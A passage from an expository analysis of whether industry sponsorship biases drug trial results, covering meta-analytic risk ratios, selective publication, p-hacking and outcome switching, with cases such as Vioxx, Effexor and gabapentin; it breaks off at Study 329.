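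Most of the results are risk ratios. Here a risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with some feature, divided by the share of other studies with it:

$$RR=\frac{\text{share among industry-sponsored studies}}{\text{share among other studies}}$$

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report favourable efficacy results. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would do so, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58 to 69. This ratio is an average across many fields and can't hold everywhere, because where 80% of independent studies are favourable, it would imply that more than 100% of sponsored studies are.

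| Feature compared | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Review's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 | – |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | – |

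Nineteen papers also compared the size of the drugs' effects, but their findings varied, and they reported the effects too differently to combine. So the review shows that sponsored studies favour the product more often, but not how much larger a benefit they report.

The Cochrane review's searches ended in 2015, and Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 version in August 2026. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* has newer figures. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of trials with mixed funding. But that comparison has no independently funded group, so it can't update the review's figure of 1.27.

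### What a risk-of-bias assessment examines

Sponsored trials might look better because they are badly run. Reviewers check this with a risk-of-bias assessment, a standard checklist of a trial's safeguards. Jørgensen, Paludan-Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, describe Cochrane's original version, which covers:

- whether a properly random sequence determined each patient's treatment
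- whether the people enrolling patients could foresee the next assignment
- whether patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment
- whether the people measuring outcomes knew
- how much outcome data is missing
- whether the investigators reported their outcomes selectively
- any other source of bias

The reviewer rates each item as low, high or unclear risk.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they generated random sequences, concealed assignments, handled follow-up or selectively reported results. Sponsored studies did better on blinding. Better blinding should make it harder for a hopeful investigator to exaggerate a drug's benefit, so it can't explain why sponsored studies are more favourable.

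These checks are fairly crude. Jørgensen and colleagues found that reviewers had marked at least one item "unclear" in 89% of 1,242 trials. In a 2013 talk, *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, Jonathan Sterne of the University of Bristol said that reviewers' ratings of selective reporting were unreliable. The lack of a difference on that item is therefore weak evidence. Comparing papers with their protocols is a better way to find outcome switching.

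Lundh and colleagues concluded that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, through a bias that standard assessments can't explain, but other explanations remain. An invented example shows how the whole effect could arise without any influence. Suppose that every trial is sound and every researcher honest, that half of all candidate drugs work, and that a trial is favourable for 90% of drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. Independent researchers test candidates at random, so 50% of their trials are favourable. A company first runs a rough screen, which passes 80% of the drugs that work and 40% of the rest. Two thirds of the drugs it goes on to test then work, and 63% of its trials are favourable, which gives a risk ratio of 1.27.

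Selective publication could produce the same ratio, and a risk-of-bias assessment can't detect it because reviewers apply the checklist only to the trials they have. The next comparison, of the same drugs under different sponsors, covers how many trials go unpublished.

Even if sponsored trials had scored worse and this had explained the gap, the sponsors might still have caused the poor methods, just as the immigration teams' attitudes might have affected their choice of model.

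### Sound trials of convenient questions

A trial can have every safeguard and still address a question that suits the sponsor. The company can compare its drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats an existing treatment, or with a competing drug at a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects. It can also choose which outcome to measure. A well-blinded trial of the heart drugs could have counted irregular beats and still passed every item on the checklist. The company can also choose the patients, and a drug may do better in people who are younger or have fewer other illnesses. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, therefore treats authors' conflicts of interest as context for judging the comparator, the eligibility criteria and selective reporting.

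Sterne gave the example of VIGOR, a trial sponsored by the drug company Merck and published in 2000. It compared Merck's new painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with naproxen, an older anti-inflammatory drug. Older anti-inflammatory drugs can damage the stomach, and rofecoxib caused less of this damage. But patients on rofecoxib had five times the risk of a heart attack (95% interval 1.7 to 14.5). The trial report suggested that naproxen protects the heart. An estimated 80 million people had taken rofecoxib when Merck withdrew it in 2004, after another trial showed a raised cardiovascular risk.

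Sterne infers from what Merck stood to gain that its interests probably influenced the choice of comparator. The example is more complicated than he allows, because the comparison with naproxen made rofecoxib look good for the stomach but also exposed its danger to the heart. In a 2006 meta-analysis that he also cites, drugs of rofecoxib's class moderately raised the risk of vascular events, as did high doses of the older drugs ibuprofen and diclofenac, but high doses of naproxen did not. An equally careful trial against high-dose diclofenac might therefore have found little difference in heart attacks, and the checklist would give both trials the same rating.

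It is also hard to say whether such a choice counts as selection or influence. Of VIGOR's 13 principal authors, two were Merck employees and the other 11 had financial associations with the company. Asking what someone would have compared with rofecoxib under a public grant makes sense for an academic, but barely makes sense for an employee whose job is to test Merck's products.

Favourable wording is easier to isolate because the choice of drug, dose and comparator has already affected the results by the time anyone writes the conclusion. The risk ratio of 0.83 means that if conclusions agreed with results in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. For example, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that industry-sponsored animal experiments on statins, which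 lower cholesterol, showed smaller benefits, yet 18 of 19 reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

Of the Cochrane review's findings, the weaker agreement between results and conclusions in industry-funded studies looks most like influence. But this finding rests on six papers, and some authors may write enthusiastic conclusions whoever funds them. A company that knows their work could choose them for that reason.

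### Payments to the investigators

Research funding usually goes to an institution, while consulting and speaking fees go to the investigator. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) asked whether these personal ties predict a trial's result after accounting for its funding. Their random sample contained 195 drug trials published in major journals in 2013. For each trial, they looked for payments, employment, shares or patents that linked the first or last author to the drug's manufacturer. They checked disclosures and also ran their own searches, which found ties for 34 investigators who had not declared them despite having the chance.

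| | Trials | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one investigator with a tie | 132 | 103 (78%) |
| No tie found | 63 | 33 (52%) |

The odds ratio is 3.23, and the risk ratio is about 1.5 (78% against 52%). The odds ratio is larger because odds grow quickly at high percentages. Adjusting for industry funding raised the odds ratio slightly, to 3.57 (95% interval 1.7 to 7.7). Further adjustment for features such as sample size, type of comparator and type of outcome brought it to 3.37.

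Industry funding did not predict results once the model included trial authors' personal ties. Lundh called this unexpected, according to Applied Clinical Trials. It doesn't show that funding is harmless, because ties were present in 84% of industry-funded trials and 31% of the others, which makes the effects of funding and ties hard to separate. In *The ties that bind*, an editorial on the study, Lundh and Bero (2017) gave this overlap as one reason earlier research on authors' ties had produced conflicting results.

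Ahn and colleagues also defined industry funding broadly, putting a trial with any industry money in the same category as one that a company ran from start to finish. Since 13% of the investigators were the manufacturer's employees, a "personal tie" may partly indicate how much control the company had. Trials without industry funding would give a cleaner test of personal payments, but there were too few for a precise estimate. In those trials, the odds ratio for disclosed ties was 2.53, with an interval from 0.42 to 15.

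We can't tell from the study whether these investigators were selected or influenced. Ahn and colleagues argue that companies' search for experts would explain why ties are common, but not why they are associated with positive results. The search could explain both if companies prefer experts who already think well of the drug or who, like Morganroth, use methods that favour it.

It is also uncertain whether the payments came before the results. Ahn and colleagues searched for undisclosed ties in the two years before publication, when a trial may already have been finished. A company with a successful trial has good reason to pay the investigators to speak about it, so the result may have led to the payment. Comparing the date of each payment with the start of the trial would help, though it would not rule out selection. Selective publication may also contribute to the association between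 financial ties and positive results, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge.

Salomeh Keyhani, the senior author, told the heart-medicine news site TCTMD that the study does not prove cause and effect. In Wood's report, *Conflicting Results*, she added that it would be naive to think financial ties have no effect on an investigator. That belief is reasonable, but it is based on general knowledge about incentives, not on these 195 trials.

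Some evidence counts against the idea that companies simply test better drugs. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, which examined trials of two diabetes drugs, found less favourable results when a competitor sponsored the trial. A drug's merits do not depend on who pays for the trial. However, a competitor can choose its own dose, comparator and investigators, so the finding does not show that anyone's judgement changed.

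### Should funding count as a risk of bias?

Since the standard checklist doesn't account for the sponsorship effect, some researchers want to add funding to it. Cochrane's 2008 handbook gave reviewers that option, according to *Reporting of conflicts of interest from drug trials in Cochrane reviews*, but later guidance discouraged it. Lundh (2018), in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT) in Cochrane Reviews*, reported that 28 of 100 Cochrane reviews had included funding or conflicts of interest in the assessment anyway.

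Lisa Bero, an author of the 2017 review, argued for a funding item. Jørgensen and colleagues list her arguments, including that funding predicts results and that the existing items do not capture the bias. She also argued that bias can be present even when industry has paid for every study of a drug and reviewers have no independent studies for comparison. The best reason to accept her proposal is that funding can warn readers of bias whose cause they cannot see. They can usually find out who paid for a trial, but not which analyses the investigators tried and dropped or why they chose a particular dose.

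Sterne replied that industry trials tend to have experienced staff and carefully documented procedures, with little evidence of worse methods or more frequent fraud. He thought the main problems were selective reporting, unpublished trials and the choice of comparator. If a company withholds an unfavourable trial, the favourable one it publishes may still be accurate, but a reviewer errs by combining the published trials as if they were all the evidence. His example was the flu drug Tamiflu. He wanted reviewers to report conflicts of interest routinely, search harder for missing trials, and use network meta-analysis, which compares all the candidate treatments for a condition at once.

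Sterne is right about missing trials and comparators, because calling a sound trial biased would not tell a reader how to correct for either. He is less convincing about influence inside a trial. His confidence in industry's methods depends largely on the kinds of safeguard that existing checklists cover, and Bero objects that those checklists miss something. But Bero's evidence doesn't show that the bias they miss lies inside the trials. In the invented example above, an automatic "high risk" rating would penalize a company for screening its drugs well.

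While revising its risk-of-bias checklist in 2015, Cochrane's methods group decided to develop a separate tool for conflicts of interest. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the five domains of the revised checklist: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of outcomes and selection of the reported result. Funding is not among them. Cochrane prefers RoB 2 but still accepts the original checklist.

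Under Cochrane's standards, it is now "highly desirable" for reviewers to address conflicts of interest in the trials they include and consider how these might have affected each trial's design, its result and the combined evidence. A separate tool, TACIT, helps them decide whether a trial raises "notable concern". Cochrane has made an unpublished version available to reviewers. In *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, Lundh, Boutron and colleagues explain that reviewers assess the funders, the main academic researchers and the trial as a whole, and whether they have enough information to do so. They can then repeat their analysis without the trials of concern. If leaving those trials out changes the estimate, reviewers still have to examine the doses, comparators and missing studies to find out why.

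## The same drugs tested under different sponsors

Companies may get more favourable results than independent researchers only because they screen their drugs first or test them against weak competitors. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) rules out both explanations by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders.

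Oostrom's example is Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993. Over the next 15 years, Wyeth paid for trials of Effexor against Prozac, Eli Lilly's bestseller. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. All 17 were double-blind and measured the same standard outcomes. With only 17 trials, though, a split at least this favourable to Wyeth would turn up about one time in eight even if the funder made no difference. Oostrom therefore looked for the same pattern across antidepressants and antipsychotics.

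### How the comparison works

She started from two large meta-analyses, based on searches for every double-blind trial of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. Her main analysis uses 509 published trials with 1,215 arms, or groups of patients who get the same treatment. An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's manufacturer or marketer funded the trial, had an affiliated author, appeared in the conflict-of-interest statement or acknowledgements, or supplied the data on its website. One trial can therefore have both sponsored and unsponsored arms.

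For antidepressants, the outcome is the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks. When the company behind paroxetine sponsored a trial against placebo, 47% of patients on the drug responded on average, compared with 31% on placebo. In trials the company didn't sponsor, the figures were 25% and 23%. Paroxetine's advantage was therefore 16 percentage points in sponsored trials and 2 points in the others, which gives an estimated sponsorship effect of 14 points. The estimated effect was positive for 31 of the 42 drug combinations Oostrom could examine this way.

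To combine them, she put all outcomes on one standardised scale and estimated

$$y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\text{Sponsor}_{ij}+X_{ij}\gamma+G_{d(i),p(j)}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here y is usually the lead of arm i in trial j over the placebo, or over the least effective arm if there was no placebo. X covers the publication year and the rating scale. G gives each drug in each pair its own baseline, so that paroxetine against placebo is compared only with paroxetine against placebo. Sponsorship adds an estimated 0.17 standard deviations (β) to a drug's lead, about 49% of the average lead of 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in their trial, on a base of 39%.

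Oostrom found that companies choose more effective drugs to test and weaker competitors to test them against. Comparisons that leave out which two drugs were tested, as the Cochrane risk ratios mostly do, combine the effects of those choices with those of everything else a sponsor might influence.

### When rivals test the same pair

| Trials compared | Sponsorship effect (standard deviations) | Average lead | Effect as a share of the lead |
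|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials | 0.17 | 0.35 | 49% |
| Industry-funded and unsponsored | 0.16 | 0.41 | 39% |
| Industry-funded only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

The effect is larger among industry-funded trials because rival firms have opposite interests. If drug A really beats drug B by Δ, and each sponsor adds b to its own drug's lead, then A's maker reports A's lead as Δ + b, an independent team reports it as Δ, and B's maker reports it as Δ − b. The two makers' results differ by 2b, twice the difference between either maker's result and the independent team's.

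The percentages exaggerate the contrast because the average lead is also smaller in the industry-only comparison. The effect rises from 0.16 to 0.25 standard deviations, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.12 if the two samples are independent, so the data are consistent with the explanation but also with no difference.

The industry-only comparison is also more useful because companies paid for the trials on both sides. The experienced staff and careful procedures that Sterne credits to industry therefore can't easily explain why each company's drug does better in its own trials.

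### Did sponsors design the trials differently?

St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression, shows how a trial's design could affect its result. An unsponsored 1996 meta-analysis found that the herb worked better than placebo for mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. The trial's investigators criticised the earlier studies for giving inadequate doses of the comparison antidepressants and for blinding that patients might have seen through. Critics replied that the patients in Pfizer's trial were too seriously depressed for a herb that even its advocates recommended only for milder cases.

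Oostrom checked whether such differences explain her result. For the same drug pair, sponsored trials took place about four years earlier and had slightly older patients. They did not differ detectably in size, length, dose, severity of illness, dropout rate or the share of women. The estimate was 0.16 when she controlled for all of these characteristics, with publication dates grouped into ten-year periods, and when she compared only arms with the same minimum dose.

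In the immigration study, controlling for method could have hidden an effect of belief that worked through method. Oostrom's estimate of the sponsorship effect barely changed when she added the controls, so the features she measured probably explain little of the effect. She also predicted each drug's efficacy from those features alone, and the predictions produced a sponsorship effect 4% as large as the actual one. But the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so the features could still account for a substantial part of the effect.

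In sponsored trials the competing arm tended to do better too. In the paroxetine example, 31% of placebo patients responded with the company involved and 23% without it. Selecting trials for large leads over placebo would not raise the placebo response; if anything, it would lower it. The sponsored trials probably differed in some other way that she could not measure, perhaps in how investigators recruited or monitored patients. That difference need not have favoured the sponsor's drug, but it means that the two sets of trials were less alike than the measured features suggest.

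### Trials that never reached print

Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, so she could test whether publication depended on the result. Sponsored arms were 15 percentage points more likely to be published when their lead was one standard deviation larger. For unsponsored arms, the increase was 3 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Those 77 are only the unpublished trials that someone has found. To estimate how many others exist, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials that sponsors registered between 2006 and 2010, before enrolling patients. Her sample contained results for 23% of them. She simulated the missing trials by drawing repeatedly from the unpublished ones she had.

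| Assumption about missing trials | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| The known unpublished trials are the only ones | 20% |
| Each known unpublished trial stands for four | About 50% |
| Each trial in the whole sample, published or not, stands for four | About 90% |

Oostrom concludes that the publication filter explains most of the sponsorship effect. The 90% figure depends on the assumptions that missing trials resemble the known unpublished ones, that the registry lists every trial after 2005, and that her sample includes every registered trial that will ever be published. The calculation also counts each known unpublished trial 19 times. Some registered trials may have stopped early because too few patients enrolled. Those trials had no result to hide, but the simulation assigns them a disappointing one. But trials that a company hid completely may have gone worse than those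 that researchers or regulators obtained. Oostrom calls the calculation a back-of-the-envelope exercise and notes the large standard errors.

### The regulator's copy

The FDA's files show selective publication more directly, because a company seeking approval must report all its phase II and III trials to the agency, including those that failed. In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who studies reporting bias, and his colleagues compared these files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 older antidepressants.

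The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. Non-publication alone would have raised the share from 51% to 73%, and the favourable presentation of the 11 trials raised it to 94%. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals.

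This is a cleaner test of the filter than Oostrom's because it compares the same trials in the files and in the journals, so the drugs, investigators and patients don't differ. The files show that 51% of all finished trials were favourable and that 61% of the unfavourable ones went unpublished, which a reader of the journals alone couldn't know. They can't show what the same investigators would have found with a public grant.

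Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two appeared only in a pooled analysis that highlighted a significant result. The share of negative trials that companies reported transparently had risen from 11% in the earlier analysis to 47%. The journals' exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

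The improvement was uneven across drugs. Five of the six unpublished trials concerned one drug, vilazodone, while the companies behind the two newest drugs reported every trial transparently. With only four drugs in the sample, a change at one or two companies can look like a change across the industry. The newer trials were also about three times as large, with a median of 440 patients compared with 148, and large trials may be harder for a company to hide.

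### Did registration help?

In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began to publish only trials that had been registered before enrolling patients. If the publication filter causes much of the sponsorship effect, making trials visible in advance should reduce it. Oostrom estimates an effect of 0.22 standard deviations among trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 among later ones. The effect was 0.19 in unregistered trials and close to zero in registered ones, but this difference is significant only at the 10% level, and only 12% of her sample was registered.

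The timing fits, but a 2007 American law requiring companies to post results took effect in the same period, and attitudes toward hiding trials were changing. The mix of drugs may also matter. Oostrom can estimate an effect only where sponsorship varies, and it varied mostly for older drugs that already faced generic competition. Their makers may have had less to gain from a good result by the time of the later trials. Oostrom did find larger sponsorship effects for drugs with more prescriptions, though she notes that exaggerated results could have increased sales.

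The registration results are also hard to reconcile with the 90% figure. Oostrom's estimate that three quarters of trials are missing comes from trials registered in 2006 to 2010, which would have been published when the sponsorship effect was already small. If that many missing trials could produce nearly the whole effect, the effect should have stayed large in those years. Perhaps registered trials mostly go missing for reasons unrelated to their results, or perhaps companies hid even more trials before 2005. Either way, the ratio from the later period is a poor guide to the earlier period.

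The FDA files give a lower ratio for the earlier period. Companies published 51 of the 74 older trials, or about two in three. Those trials all took place before approval. Trials that companies run after approval could go unpublished more often, and they make up much of Oostrom's sample. Selective publication clearly accounts for a good part of the sponsorship effect, but the evidence only roughly places its share between a fifth and nearly all.

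### The same drugs, different investigators

The part of the effect that the filter doesn't explain could come from selection or influence. Wyeth could choose the psychiatrists who tested Effexor and Prozac. Oostrom's comparison holds the drugs constant but not the investigators, so her estimate includes any difference between the investigators a company picks and those who work without its money.

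Blinding limits how such a difference could affect the results. A psychiatrist who scores every patient generously raises the scores in both arms and leaves the gap between them unchanged. To help one drug, an investigator would have to recruit patients who suit it, adjust doses in its favour, or guess from the side effects who is taking it and score those patients more generously. Some investigators may do these things by habit, in which case the company selected people whose habits favoured its drug, while others may do them because of the company, which is influence. Oostrom's data don't include the patients' other illnesses, their willingness to keep taking the drug or how closely they were monitored.

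If the filter explains 90% of the effect, little is left to explain. If it explains only the 20% that comes from known unpublished trials, about 0.14 standard deviations remain, and her data can't show how much of that is due to selection and how much to influence. Comparing the same investigators under different sponsors would be a better test.

### Dropping weak drugs

Oostrom compared results for the same drug to exclude the effect of a company's choice of what to test. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) measured that effect in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*. They collected 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. Sponsors post results there directly, so journal editors don't decide what appears.

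In phase II, companies test a drug on a fairly small group of patients. Phase III trials are larger, and the FDA relies mainly on them when deciding whether to approve the drug. In industry-sponsored trials, 45.7% of phase II results and 70.6% of phase III results were significant. In trials sponsored by universities, government agencies and other non-industry groups, the share was about 35% in both phases.

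Companies could produce this rise just by abandoning drugs with disappointing results. Suppose a company has 100 phase II results, 46 of them significant, and continues developing the drugs behind 21 of the significant results and 9 of the others. Then 21 of the 30 results for the continued drugs, or 70%, are significant, even though no one altered or hid any results. This is sponsor selection of products, and it spares patients from trials of drugs that probably don't work.

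To measure it, Adda and colleagues linked each phase II trial to any later phase III trial of the same drug for the same condition. They converted p-values into z-scores, which are higher for stronger evidence and pass the usual 5% threshold at 1.96, and estimated the probability that a company continues after each result. They then weighted the phase II results by that probability. In simplified form, if wᵢ is the estimated probability of continuing after result i, the share of significant results expected in phase III is

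$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}(z_i>1.96)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where the bold 1 counts a result as one if it is significant and as zero otherwise.

| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in significant results from phase II to III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Explained by dropping weak drugs | 18.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Unexplained | 3.4 points (not significant) | 18.4 points |

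Smaller companies went on to phase III more readily, even after weak results, so selection explains less of their later success. Their phase III results also jump in frequency at the 5% threshold, which suggests that some companies concealed results that fell short. Adda and colleagues found no such jump for less important outcomes. They also didn't find the narrow spike just past the threshold that would suggest people had adjusted results to reach it. They had excluded data from Colgate-Palmolive, which would have produced a spike because the company entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently meaning "0.05 or less".

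The method assumes that a drug's z-score should on average be the same in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. A larger phase III trial gives a higher z-score for the same real benefit, which would make the unexplained part too big, but drugs that were lucky in phase II tend to do worse in phase III, which would make it too small. These errors could explain the contrast in the table only if they differed between large and small companies. They might, since small companies may depend on a single drug and put all their resources into its phase III trial. The unexplained 18.4 points are therefore an estimate, possibly too high or too low, of the combined effect of hidden and manipulated results, and Adda and colleagues can't separate the two.

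### Who leaves more trials unreported?

Wherever recent figures separate companies from academic and other non-commercial sponsors, the companies report trial results more often. *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia*, which covers registered trials up to 2025, found results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 48% of completed industry trials and 4% of the others. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, writing as head of the FDA's drug centre, cites new research in which large companies generally reported results better than academic medical centres. He links this to the companies having whole departments for regulatory work.

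Earlier analyses found the same ranking. The Publication Plan's *Less than half of US clinical trials report results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) describes an analysis of 4,209 American trials in which industry sponsors reported results on time for 50% of their trials and other sponsors for 34%. An older European analysis, covered in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Half of EU clinical trials not complying with guidelines, study finds*, found a wider gap, 68.1% for industry against 11.0% for others.

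Companies are still far from full disclosure. In March 2026 the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results, after finding none for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required to report them. Its commissioner blamed companies for suppressing unfavorable results, but the agency did not publish separate figures for companies and universities. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, which also does not separate the two, reports that 98 of the first 234 trials due under the new European rules had no substantive results. Sponsors had also uploaded 47 documents as results that lacked the number of participants, data on some main outcomes, or both.

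A high rate of missing trials biases the published results only if reporting depends on how the trials turned out. If a university fails to report half of its favourable trials and half of its unfavourable ones, the favourable share stays the same, although doctors and patients lose the information. A company that reports every success and half of its failures leaves a smaller share of its trials unreported but makes its drug look better than it is. In Oostrom's data, 85% of both sponsored and unsponsored arms came from published trials, but publication clearly depended on how well the drug had done only among the sponsored arms.

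## Protocols compared with published papers

A published trial may not report the result it was set up to measure. Before a trial starts, its investigators name a primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment, and usually several secondary outcomes. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those named in advance, without saying so. To detect it, a reviewer compares the published paper with the trial's plan, which may be a protocol approved by an ethics committee, an entry in a public registry or a company's internal file. The reviewer looks in the paper for each planned outcome and analysis, and notes whether the investigators dropped the primary outcome, made it secondary, measured it at a different time or introduced a new one.

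### How a swap turns a failure into a success

Suppose that investigators give a new painkiller to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. The primary outcome in their protocol is the share of patients whose pain has halved after 12 weeks. Pain halves in 40 patients on the drug and 38 on placebo (p = 0.77), so the trial finds no benefit. But the investigators also ask about sleep after four weeks, and 52 patients on the drug are sleeping better, compared with 36 on placebo (p = 0.02). If they present sleep as the primary outcome and leave out pain, readers will think the trial succeeded, even though every number in the paper is accurate.

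The p-value for sleep is misleading because the investigators picked sleep after seeing the results. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures k independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is

$$1-0.95^k$$

If a drug works no better than a placebo and a trial tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. Some false positives would favour the placebo, and the chance of at least one favouring the drug is 22%. Outcomes in real trials are usually correlated, which lowers these figures, but trials often have more than ten outcomes, which raises them.

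Investigators can also keep an outcome's name and change its definition. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.94 and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis showed how much the choice of definition could change the result, but it did not show that the original investigators had chosen theirs for the result it gave.

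### Danish protocols and five leading journals

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared 102 published trials with their protocols, which two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. The trials had a median of 27 outcomes. In 82 trials, the protocol or the paper defined a primary outcome, and in 51 (62%) the two differed in a major way on primary outcomes. None of the papers mentioned the change. Chan and colleagues also asked the investigators whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said they had not, but the protocols and papers showed that all 42 had.

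Significant results were more likely to appear in full, with odds 2.4 times as high for benefits and 4.7 times as high for harms. Changes to primary outcomes had no such clear direction, favouring significant results in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, with the other 21 mixed or unclear. These changes could still have favoured one treatment, because Chan and colleagues recorded whether a result was significant but not which treatment it favoured. For example, dropping a significant result that favoured the placebo helps the drug, but it would be counted as a change towards non-significance.

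The COMPare project, based at Oxford, tried to correct such papers as they appeared. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change. Even so, 58 of 67 trials (87%) needed a correction letter. On average, each paper added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received.

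The 87% includes every trial that breached the reporting standard, even by leaving out one secondary outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the changes favoured the treatment, and they broke their results down by journal rather than by funder, so their project can't show whether sponsors were responsible.

Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship", since planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices. That is true, but the CONSORT reporting standard already allows changes if the paper declares them. Two journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned outcomes they printed.

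Some of the investigators had better answers. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 trial teams. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, said it had fixed its outcomes before anyone unblinded the data. Goldacre and colleagues considered this too late, because CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after a trial starts. They were right about disclosure, but the timing matters for bias because investigators who don't yet know which patients received which drug can't easily pick the outcome that favours one drug. Another team objected that COMPare counted every time point as a separate outcome, so repeated measurements of depression and anxiety were counted as 21 undeclared outcomes in its trial.

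### The gabapentin documents

When investigators drop an outcome, reviewers usually can't see its result, so they can't tell what effect the change had. A lawsuit made such results available for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that Pfizer sold as Neurontin. Consumers and health insurers sued the company over its marketing of the drug for uses the FDA had not approved, such as migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. In 2009, Swaroop Vedula and colleagues compared the protocols and internal reports of 20 or 21 company trials (accounts differ) with the published articles. According to NEJM Clinician, 12 of the trials had been published, and in eight of these the primary outcome differed from the planned one.

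The direction of the changes was much clearer in the gabapentin trials than in Denmark. The Pharma Letter's *Pfizer disputes NEJM findings of skewing data on Neurontin* quotes the finding that trials with a non-significant result on the planned primary outcome were either not published in full or published with a different primary outcome. Five of the eight published trials that favoured gabapentin had a changed primary outcome. Of the 28 primary outcomes in the published reports, 12 were new.

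In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors and noted that the comparison came from a report created for litigation. *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents* acknowledges that Kay Dickersin, one of Vedula's co-authors, received the documents to prepare a report for the plaintiffs' lawyers. Murrie's experiment with forensic experts gives a reason to worry that working for one side may have biased her. But whether an outcome appears in both a protocol and a paper is largely a matter of record, so allegiance could have had little effect on the count.

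The bigger limitation is that these trials came to light through lawsuits over a drug whose marketing already looked suspect. Pfizer had paid $430 million in fines and penalties over that marketing in 2004. One company's trials of one drug can't show how common the practice was, and the documents include no independently funded trials for comparison.

Litigation can also provide evidence of motive, which protocols and papers can't. In *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) used the company's emails and memoranda to trace how it planned publications on the same four uses. Some of the authors worked at a law firm.

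### Study 329

Reanalyzing the patients' data goes further than comparing documents. In Study 329, the drug company SmithKline Beecham tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents with major depression. In the double-blind trial, 275 patients aged 12 to 18 received paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo, according to MDedge. The investigators' 2001 paper presented paroxetine as effective.

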